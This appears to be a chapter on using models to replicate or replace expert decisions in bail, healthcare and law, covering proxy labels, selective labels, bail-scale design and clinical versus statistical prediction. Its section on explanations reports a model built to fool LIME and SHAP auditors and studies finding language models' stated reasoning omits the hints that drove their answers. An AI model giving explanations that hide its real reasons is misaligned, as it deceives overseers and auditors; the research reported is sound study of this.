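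The magistrates also differed greatly from one another. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result in 76% of them, while two different magistrates agreed in only about 55%. For one pair of magistrates, the models gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Pooling all 21 magistrates' records will produce a compromise that may match no individual magistrate and that no court has adopted as policy. Copying only the best magistrate requires a standard for "best" that the decisions themselves do not provide.

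A model that copies experts can also pick up habits that nobody would defend if they saw them written down. In a study by Manchanda and colleagues, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful facts for predicting the decisions of 12 magistrates. This does not prove that race influenced the decisions, because it may have stood in for something missing from the database. The study does not propose replacing magistrates, but a model fitted to reproduce their decisions would use race in either case. Removing race from the data would not fully solve the problem if other facts carry much of the same information.

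Some of the errors a model copies from experts go unnoticed because every expert makes them. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In a large American study, Black patients reported much more pain than other patients, and the gap barely narrowed when researchers compared knees with the same grade. The extra pain may have come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or from something inside it that the grade missed. A model trained on radiologists' grades could not have settled this, because even a perfect copy would miss whatever the radiologists missed.

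A team of computer scientists, economists and a physician therefore trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score instead of the radiologists' grade. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others. The average gap in pain between Black patients and the rest was 10.6 points on the study's scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it was not simply recognising the patient's race from the image.

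The diversity of the patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. The network's score explained almost five times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, but only 2.3 times as much when the researchers left Black patients out of the training data.

This could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgeons selected patients with severe pain and severe arthritis, using the network's score instead of the grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery, and could not say which features of the image the network relied on. Its score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Still, the result shows that the X-rays contained information about pain that the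 experts' scale had left out for decades.

### When the outcome is a poor proxy

An outcome in a database is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and human decisions may have shaped it as much as they shape an expert's rating. The knee study therefore doesn't show that builders should always prefer outcomes to opinions.

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Each year the software predicted every patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile qualified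 automatically for the programme. Those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

The tool predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the automatic threshold, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked them below equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor even when they are insured, and that mistrust and doctors' own attitudes reduce the care Black patients receive.

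To measure the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a more practical test, they trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the model trained on cost. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat illness, which the hospital has to decide.

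The doctors who reviewed the referrals did little to correct the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with the same score. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Changing the label reduced the bias far more than the doctors' review did. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label combining cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

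For other decisions, no later event could serve as the label. Whether an applicant deserved a place, or whether a message amounted to harassment, is a matter of judgement even when all the facts are known. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) criticises the assumption that a model which predicts facts is automatically suited to supporting such judgements. A school that wants a tool to apply its harassment rule needs examples that people have judged against that rule, not just labels recording whether a message contains an insult. Copying human judgement is then the right aim, although the school still has to choose whose judgement to copy.

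### Selective labels

Outcome data are also incomplete when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A court learns whether a defendant will return to court only if the judge releases him, and a bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Information that judges had but the database lacks can distort a model as well as the test of a model. Suppose judges release young men with long records only when a relative turns up to vouch for them, and most of these men then return to court. The database shows each man's record and whether he returned, but not whether a relative vouched for him. A model trained on it would rate young men with long records as low risk, and a court that relied on the model would start releasing those who had nobody to vouch for them.

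This problem arises in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Nobody can know how many of the other 26.4% would have missed one if released. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict missed court dates from the current charge, criminal record and age.

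The researchers noticed that the problem arises only when the model would release someone whom a judge jailed. If the model recommends jailing someone whom a judge released, the records show what that person did, so the benefit of jailing him is known. They therefore designed a comparison that never required releasing anybody.

Judges in the same courthouse differ in strictness but receive similar cases, because it is more or less chance which judge is on duty. The study used this to compare the model with stricter judges. It took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and simulated jailing some of them, starting with those the model rated riskiest. The stricter judges had jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient judges and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. By following the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction while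 jailing only 6.3 points more. Jailing the full 13 points in that order would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%.

The paper's better-known figures come from a simulation that applied the model's ranking to every defendant. The simulation released some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. On that basis, the model could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without more missed court dates. These estimates assume that jailed and released defendants with the same record would have behaved alike. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results when they assumed that jailed defendants were much riskier than released defendants with similar records, but the comparison between lenient and strict judges is still the stronger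 evidence because it needs no such assumption.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the label fits the legal question unusually well. New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Sentencing also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse, which no database records, so a better prediction of reoffending would not by itself show that a judge's sentences were wrong. The choice of label mattered even for bail. A model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery could have reduced those crimes by 57.3% without increasing detention. Other states do allow judges to consider public safety, so someone has to decide which of these outcomes the tool should predict.

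Selective labels are still a problem for newer systems. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that the data for evaluating an AI system usually come from the human decisions it is supposed to improve. D'Amour credits Ben-Michael and colleagues, who carried out the Dane County bail study, with giving a firmer statistical basis to the informal methods evaluators had been using. A more capable model does not remove the difficulty, because the same outcomes are missing whichever model is used.

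### Whether an imitator can surpass its teacher

The bootstrapping studies suggest that a model trained on human decisions can be better than the humans, and the New York data allow a much larger test. Besides their model of defendants' behaviour, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict whether judges would jail a defendant, using no information about who had missed court. They then repeated the comparison between lenient and strict judges, this time selecting defendants for jail in order of how likely the model predicted judges were to jail them.

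This imitation outperformed the judges it imitated. For example, the second most lenient fifth of judges had jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. With the imitation, the same reduction required jailing only 4.7 points more. Part of the advantage might have come from pooling many judges' opinions, so the researchers also built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These beat the actual decisions too. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, the model of the judges' decisions again outperformed the decisions themselves.

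The judges had more information than the model because they could see the defendant and hear the arguments. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were mostly responding to noise, such as their own mood or the defendant's appearance. In lens model terms, C was too small to make up for the judges' inconsistency.

This finding and the one from the Harris County files can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In Harris County, the researchers traced unpredictable decisions to real facts about the case. A judge may respond to such a fact, like a violent detail in the police report, but give it too much weight as a sign that the defendant will not return. Manchanda and colleagues did not examine what defendants did after release, so they cannot say whether the magistrates' exceptions were good ones. Harris County magistrates may also base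 bail decisions on a victim's safety, which the New York label did not include.

A model that copies an expert can therefore outperform the expert by being more consistent, but it keeps the expert's systematic errors. In the lens model, replacing the expert with the copy raises Rs to 1 but does not change G. If all the judges overestimate the risk posed by young defendants, so will the copy. In New York, imitating the judges achieved roughly half of the improvement that came from predicting missed court dates directly. The other half required a label that did not depend on the judges' opinions of risk.

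Language models have followed a similar path. A model trained only to imitate the work of many authors can answer a wider range of questions than any one of them. Later, the model is trained on problems whose answers can be checked. It attempts each problem many times, a program checks which attempts reach the correct answer, and the training makes the steps behind those attempts more likely. No human needs to have written a solution like the one the model finds. In mathematics and programming, models trained this way can do well beyond what most of the people whose text they learned from could do.

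The old objection to imitation therefore has little force against current models on tasks of this kind. How much the same training can improve decisions about people depends on what a model's output can be checked against. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, but hospitals mainly biopsy patients whom a doctor already suspects of having cancer, so the labels are again selective. Courts can check whether released defendants returned to court. For a question such as which applicant most deserves a place, developers have to use people's ratings or a proxy, and more training will fit a model more closely to that proxy whether or not it was a good choice. Further training on the health-cost label would have made the hospital's software better at predicting costs, but Black patients would still have had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

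## Fixing what the inputs and outputs mean

A model trained on missed court dates learns to predict whatever the court recorded as a missed date. People decide what goes into the record, what each answer on a form stands for, and which word the judge hears as the result. These choices are easy to overlook because the program's arithmetic looks the same whatever people choose. Kentucky published enough about the bail scale it used from March 2011 to June 2013 to show who made these choices.

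### One score from the court file to the judge's telephone

The scale was meant to predict two events, a new arrest and a "failure to appear". Courts usually record a failure to appear when a judge issues a warrant for someone who missed a hearing. *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022) reports that some judges issue the warrant at once, some wait until the end of the day, and others give the defendant time to come in. *Failures to Appear*, a page by the campaign group Mapping Pretrial Injustice, adds that five missed dates in one case count as five failures in some places and as one in others. The definition can vary even for a single tool. The PSA's makers tell courts to count only missed hearings that lead to a warrant or something similar, but *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* describes its outcome as missing a scheduled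 court date.

The record of missed hearings also groups together very different behaviour. In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin (2018) distinguishes between defendants who flee the area, those who stay but keep avoiding court, and those whose absence the court could have prevented cheaply. In American data from 2009, 17% of released felony defendants missed at least one hearing, but only 3% were still missing a year later.

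The cues were the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions, which a pretrial officer filled in after interviewing each arrested person in jail and checking what they said. The instructions for the questions, which Albright reproduces, were often narrower or broader than the questions' wording suggests.

| Wording on the form | What counted as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Verified local address for the past 12 months | At least five people, reached through the defendant's phone, confirmed it |
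| Sufficient means of support | Work, study, retirement, disability benefits, caring for a child or disabled relative, or living with someone who paid the bills |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | Three or more drug or alcohol convictions in the past five years, or longer if the defendant had spent time in prison |

A man who had lived in one house for ten years, but whose friends did not answer the phone, got the same two points as a man with no address. A heavy drinker with no convictions got no points for alcohol abuse.

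Officers also made mistakes. After Kentucky Pretrial Services computerised its records in 2006, managers found far more errors than they expected, according to the agency's *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013). They blamed poor training or careless work, and spent about two years retraining staff, testing every officer and sending faulty records back to the counties for correction.

The agency started in 1976 with a point scale from a New York bail experiment and revised it over the years on the advice of officers, jailers, clerks and judges. *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation* (Austin, Ocker and Bhati, 2010) was the first test of the scale by anyone outside the agency. It found a strong association between the risk bands and defendants' later conduct. On 18 March 2011 the agency dropped one question, changed the weights of seven others and moved the start of the "high"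 band from 13 points to 14.

Suppose a man had a pending case, three recent misdemeanour drug convictions, no verified address and no means of support, but had a friend willing to come to court with him. He would have scored 10 (moderate risk) on 17 March and 14 (high risk) on 18 March. Suppose a second man also had such a friend, and his only points came from one non-violent felony, for which he had missed a hearing and was now on probation. His score would have fallen from 7 (moderate) to 4 (low) between the same dates.

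The names of the bands were another choice. Most people labelled "high risk" turn up for court, though the label sounds like a forecast that they won't. *Disparate Justice*, from the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, reports that 63% of released defendants at the highest risk of missing court appeared, compared with 79% of all released defendants. A more accurate name would be "less likely than most to appear, but still likely to".

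The legislature then attached legal consequences to these names. The state's bail statute, reproduced in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, orders courts to release a defendant without first demanding money if the defendant "poses low risk of flight" and meets two similar tests. The statute expresses risk in words, so whoever sets the cutoffs on the scale largely determines whom it covers. Kentucky replaced the scale with the PSA in July 2013. A law firm's page, Adams Attorneys' *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release*, describes a later range of 2 to 12 points, with "high" starting at 10. Different people could then be classed as "low" or "moderate" risk without any change to those words in the statute.

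Finally, an officer telephoned a judge, who usually decided within minutes and without seeing the defendant. McKay notes that the judge heard the defendant's band but not the score. Defendants with 6 and 13 points were therefore reported in the same band, and a defendant with 14 in the next one. After June 2011, a judge could depart from a recommendation of release with a phrase such as "flight risk". Gouldin points out that judges use that phrase for anyone who might miss court, including people with no plan to flee.

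### Changing the recommendation but not the prediction

Albright's study is the best evidence that a score's effect depends on the message attached to it. It found that recommendations alone made judges more lenient. The June 2011 law recommended release without money bail only for low and moderate ratings, and did not change the points or bands.

Albright tested two explanations of how a recommendation might work. If it only gives judges information about risk, it should have changed nothing, since judges could already get the ratings. If it protects judges from blame when a released defendant causes trouble, release without money bail should have become more common only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

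The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The court's data included only the bands, so Albright calculated each defendant's points from the recorded facts. The same law had also required police to stop arresting people for some minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in which defendants came before the judges would not be mistaken for a change in how the judges made decisions.

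After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half. But the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which had previously been optional. To separate the effects of the two changes, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points.

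- After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.
- Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because fewer defendants below the line had felony convictions.
- The remaining 6.2 points are the effect of the recommendation, plus whatever came from judges hearing ratings they used to ignore.

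The line between low and moderate risk helps to measure that last part, because the recommendation was the same on both sides of it. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Even if the ratings had their largest possible effect in the other 20%, the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so Albright calculates an increase of 30 to 40%.

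A second check used people charged with misdemeanours who had no points. Their rate of release without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, although a judge hardly needs a rating to see that such people are low risk.

The result is convincing evidence that the recommendation mattered, though the exact size of the effect is less certain because the data cover less than three months before the law. The evidence on why it mattered is weaker. The recommendation came from the legislature, and a judge who rejected it had to give a reason. Judges may have been avoiding blame, obeying the law or saving themselves trouble, and we can't tell these motives apart from the data.

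The cut-off was a policy choice. Albright calculates that matching the judges' existing leniency would have meant recommending release only for scores below 4, but the state set the cut-off at 14. Both cut-offs use the same predictions, and more accurate predictions would not show which was right.

The recommendation changed the type of bail more than the number of people in jail. The American Constitution Society found little or no effect on incarceration rates. Kentucky Pretrial Services reports that non-financial release rose from 50% to 66%, while the overall release rate rose by only 5%. Some of the people released without having to pay would probably have paid their bail under the old system.

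Judges also reacted differently to the same recommendation. In a March 2024 draft, Albright reported that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The 2025 version of the paper omits this finding, so it is best treated as provisional.

### Whether a program's symbols mean anything to the program

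Some philosophers think these episodes reflect a general fact about computers. Their argument goes as follows.

1. A program handles symbols by their form alone. The bail scale adds seven points when a certain box contains "yes", whatever question is printed beside the box.
2. Form does not fix what a symbol stands for. The same boxes and weights could score people applying for a loan.
3. What the symbols stand for therefore depends on the people who write the questions, enter the answers and read the results.
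4. Those people and their circumstances can change while the program stays the same.
5. So the message can change while the program stays the same.

The best-known defence of the first three steps is John Searle's 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. In his view, its symbols have meaning only because its programmers and users give it to them, much as ink on a page means something only because people read it.

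In their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, computer scientist Terry Winograd and former Chilean minister Fernando Flores argued that a designer has to list in advance the objects and properties a program will deal with, and that the program cannot take account of anything else. They also argued that using language involves making commitments to other people. An officer who tells a judge that an address is "verified" vouches for it and can get into trouble if it is false, whereas a program that prints the same word makes no commitment.

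John McCarthy saw a more fixable problem. He complained in *Common Sense Knowledge* that the medical program MYCIN recommended a treatment without any prognosis. It could not predict when a patient might go home or what harm penicillin might do, so the doctor had to. McCarthy wanted to give programs more knowledge, and current language models can answer both questions. Searle would reply that giving a computer more knowledge only gives it more symbols.

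One of the three main replies to Searle is that meaning comes from causal links to the world. A thermometer reading is about temperature because temperature causes it, whether or not anybody looks. In the same way, a court's database entry is about warrants because warrants cause clerks to make it. Searle answered an early version of this reply by adding a camera to the room. The camera's signals reach the man inside as more symbols, and he still doesn't know what they are about.

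Another reply, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, is that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. Someone who uses "fever" correctly in every conversation and acts on it properly has grasped the word, and grasping it requires nothing further in the mind. On this view, a system that uses words well enough could mean something by them.

The third reply comes from trained models and challenges step 3 most strongly. In *Emergent World Representations*, published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. No designer wrote this representation, and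 the model was using it. A defender of Searle can still say that only the researchers connect the pattern with a board, but this is harder to say of a structure that a model learned and relies on than of a box on a form.

The dispute makes less difference to step 5 than it seems, because a reader can understand a word without knowing how a particular office has used it. In 2020, Michigan passed a law that gives many defendants who miss court for the first time 48 hours to come in before a judge issues a warrant. An absence that used to be recorded as a failure to appear may now lead to no warrant. A court clerk from another state understands the words "failure to appear" but would misread Michigan's records without knowing about the change.

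A change in court procedure can have a similar effect. Kennedy and colleagues report that failures to appear in New Jersey fell from 20% to less than 1% after courts began holding hearings by video. The pandemic changed much else at the time, so video may not explain the whole drop. Still, a score fitted to earlier years would have stayed the same for each defendant and greatly overstated the chance of a missed hearing.

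An agency needs a written definition for every field, stating what event the field records, who enters it and from what date the definition applies. It should retest the tool when the law or office procedure changes, and ask the people who read the output what they think it means. Even if every score is correct, a judge may wrongly believe that most "high risk" defendants will abscond.

If hearing notes record that a defendant was in hospital, a language model can distinguish that absence from a deliberate one, which a yes-or-no field cannot. Kennedy and colleagues suggest recording a "nonappearance" when the defendant tries to put things right within a set time, and an "abscondence" otherwise. But a court must still choose the time limit and decide whether to hold an absence against someone who could not find childcare.

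### Vehicles in the park and the British Nationality Act

Even a careful definition can leave some cases undecided. In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

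Hart's explanation is that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in cases they never imagined. When the first electric scooter arrives at the park gate, nobody has yet weighed the peace of the park against the convenience of riders, so reading the rule more closely will not settle whether to let the scooter in.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the core is less settled than Hart thought. Suppose veterans want to mount a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. If Fuller is right, a programmer who lists cars and trucks as vehicles has already made an assumption about the rule's purpose.

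Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London made the most famous attempt to turn a statute into a program. Their 1986 article *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* translated much of the 1981 Act into if-then rules. Under the Act's first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is "settled" there. Written as a rule, this is roughly "x is a citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom on date y, y is after the Act took effect, z is a parent of x, and z was a citizen or settled on date y." The program works backwards from the question of citizenship to the facts it needs, as MYCIN worked backwards from an organism's identity.

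The terms of the Act differ greatly in how much a program can do with them.

| Term in the 1981 Act | What a program can do | What an official must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Born after the Act took effect | Compare two dates | Whether the birth record is genuine |
| Settled in the United Kingdom | Apply the Act's definition | Whether the person is "ordinarily resident", a term within that definition |
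| Absent for no more than 450 days in five years | Count the days | Whether special circumstances justify waiving the limit |
| Sufficient knowledge of English, Welsh or Scottish Gaelic | Check a test result | Which test and what mark are sufficient |
| Good character | Ask the user | The whole question |

Sergot and colleagues knew that the Act contained vague terms. Their program could prompt its user to decide whether such a term applied, and they suggested that rules of thumb drawn from past decisions might help. A different problem came from the provision that treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A program can reach that conclusion when its database contains no contrary evidence, but the evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked for it.

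The legal scholar Philip Leith attacked the whole approach in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, also from 1986. Leith thought the programmers had mistaken the text of a statute for the law, which takes shape only as courts and officials interpret the text. The phrase "ordinarily resident" supports him, since the House of Lords had to settle its meaning in a 1982 judgment about student grants. But the objection goes too far if it means that nothing in the Act was fit for coding. Counting days abroad is tedious and people get it wrong, and most applicants' dates of birth are not in dispute.

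The Act also shows how a symbol's meaning can change. For births before July 2006, it generally counted a man as a child's father only if the child was legitimate. Parliament then widened the definition. A program that uses the question "Is z the father of x?" would run as before, but the correct answer had changed for many children of unmarried couples.

A current language model can use the official guidance on good character to predict, perhaps quite well, what a caseworker would decide. Where practice is settled, that prediction may be all an office needs. If a case raises a question that officials have never decided, the model can at best predict their decision, and somebody with authority still has to make it.

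### What "30% risk" says about one person

Suppose a tool estimates a woman's risk of missing court at 30%. If the tool is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 past defendants with her score missed a hearing. The 30% describes how often people in that group missed court and doesn't determine whether she will attend.

She also belongs to many other groups. Among people with her score, perhaps 15% of those with steady jobs miss court, and 45% of those who live far from the courthouse. If she has a steady job and lives far away, all three figures can be correct, but none is the single correct figure for her. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*, which John Venn described in 1866.

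A common answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but each added fact shrinks the group, and a full description of the woman would leave only her. The builders of a tool decide where to stop when they choose its cues, usually without thinking of it as a choice about her. Geography alone can matter a great deal. R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively* cites a study of four Arizona counties in which the share of defendants who missed at least one hearing ranged from 24% to 50%.

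The choice of model matters as well. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx and colleagues tested this on records of defendants scored by the court risk tool COMPAS. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one could give the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the models within that 1% the builder picked. A model's overall accuracy hardly justifies telling one of those people that the data showed they were high risk.

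The figure is still useful. A court with 1,000 such defendants can expect about 300 to miss a hearing and plan its reminders accordingly. For a single defendant, if nothing more is known about her, 30% is a reasonable basis for a bet. But it does not measure a fixed tendency in her. It also depends on the court treating her as it treated the people in the data, and a text message or a video link might lower the risk considerably. Although the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Pretrial Risk Assessment 101* is an official brief that strongly favours these tools, it says they cannot accurately predict what a specific individual will do.

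### When the explanation is not the cause

With Kentucky's scale, the list of points fully explains why a defendant scored 14. The rules MYCIN printed were also the ones it had used, though Clancey showed that they left out the medical reasons behind them. More complex models do not come with such a list, so developers often produce the explanation by a separate process, which can get the cause wrong.

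Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a model's scores using only its inputs and outputs. They run many altered versions of a person's record through the model, measure how the score changes, and summarise which facts seem to matter. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, describes a model built to classify real defendants by race alone, but to use an irrelevant feature when it detected the artificial records that the two methods generate. The explanations often pointed to the irrelevant feature and hid the role of race. An agency therefore cannot rely on such an explanation to prove that a supplier's model does not use race. Because this model was designed to deceive, the result does not show how often ordinary explanations mislead.

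Language models give fluent explanations for their answers, which makes the problem harder to notice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations justified the wrong answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

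Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both and may well have different rates, so an agency needs results for the model it uses.

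Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The answer, 95, was right, and carrying the one is a valid way to reach it, but the model had used a different method.

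A benefits office can check a model's explanation by changing details of a case and running it again. If the explanation for a recommended refusal is a missing payslip, staff can add the payslip. If the model still recommends refusal, the missing payslip was at most one of the reasons, though it might have been enough by itself if another fault was too. Staff can also change something that should make no difference, such as the claimant's name. If that changes the recommendation, and repeated runs show that the change is not just random, the model is using something that its explanation left out.

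## Testing the tool against the unaided expert

Even when an agency cannot find out why a model recommended a refusal, it can count how often the model's predictions come true and how often its staff's do. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula, given the same facts about a person, would better predict an outcome with only a few possible values, such as whether a prisoner will break the terms of parole. He concluded that the formula would do at least as well. Seventy years of studies mostly support him, though partly because of how the studies score predictions.

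### What makes a comparison fair

The expert and the formula have to predict the same cases from the same information. Researchers also have to test the formula on people whose records they did not use to build it, because a formula can fit chance patterns in its original data. Finally, someone other than the expert should record what happened. The test of MYCIN's prescriptions mostly failed to meet this last requirement, because it relied mainly on other doctors' opinions.

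*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that researchers often break the rule about equal information. The expert usually has extra facts, in which case the result is clear only if the formula still wins. In one study, a hospital doctor made better predictions about critically ill patients than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. But the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so his advantage may have come from extra information or from better judgement. A later version, APACHE-III, beat doctors' predictions of which patients would survive to leave hospital.

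Pennsylvania's parole system shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once. Between October 1977 and May 1978, the parole board decided 743 cases after an interviewer had met the prisoner and rated his prospects. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case and released 84.7% of the prisoners. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for reasons ranging from new crimes to technical breaches of parole. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to who failed, with no correlation above 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

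Dawes and colleagues present this as a typical win for the formula, but the comparison put the interviewers at a disadvantage. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody could learn whether they were right about the prisoners who stayed in prison. The study is good evidence that the interviewers could not rank the people they had agreed to release, but much weaker evidence that they could not spot the worst risks. The board also decided what counted as a failure, so the outcomes were not fully independent of the people being tested.

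A difference in caution can also look like a difference in skill. Suppose a rule for ruling out a disease finds 95 of 100 sick patients and a doctor finds 85, but the rule also sends twice as many healthy people for tests. The doctor might match the rule by ordering more tests. In the few studies that have compared such rules with doctors' own judgement, the rules were rarely better, and the differences probably came mainly from different thresholds for further testing. A fair test would compare how many sick patients the rule and the doctor each find at the same number of false alarms.

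### The evidence since 1928

In the earliest study that Meehl found, Ernest Burgess took the records of 1,000 men who had appeared before the Illinois parole board and scored each man on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Each favourable factor earned one point. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

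Using ten points as the pass mark, Burgess then compared his tally with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Recht (2025) gives the results in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

| Who predicted | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation | Left some men undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Yes |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Yes |
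| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% | No |

The tally matched the better psychiatrist in each column without skipping the difficult cases. It had one unfair advantage, because Burgess tested it on the same men he had used to build it, giving a point to any category of men who had violated parole less often than average. Meehl thought this mattered little, because the sample was large and Burgess had not fitted any weights. Nobody recorded how many of the 21 factors the psychiatrists had considered.

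Two later reviews pooled studies of this kind. William Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 predictions. The formula was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. When the formula was more accurate, the margin was often large. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) used 48 predictions by mental health practitioners. The formula was more accurate in 52% of them, the two were about even in 38%, and the practitioner was more accurate in 10%. On average, the formula was about 13% more accurate.

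Recht sums up Meehl's position as the claim that statistical prediction is never worse than expert judgement. The counts support a slightly weaker claim, that experts do win, but rarely, and that some of their wins may come from extra information or luck. The near-ties deserve as much attention as the wins, because in roughly four or five comparisons out of ten, accuracy gave no strong reason to prefer either side. In those cases an agency could reasonably have chosen on cost, speed or people's other reasons for wanting a human decision.

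### Why scoring by averages favours the formula

Many clinicians found these results hard to accept because every patient is different. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected in 1942 that a group's reoffending rate does not give any one member's chance of reoffending. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied a decade later that if each patient were truly unique, doctors could not learn from experience either, since they too choose treatments they have seen work before.

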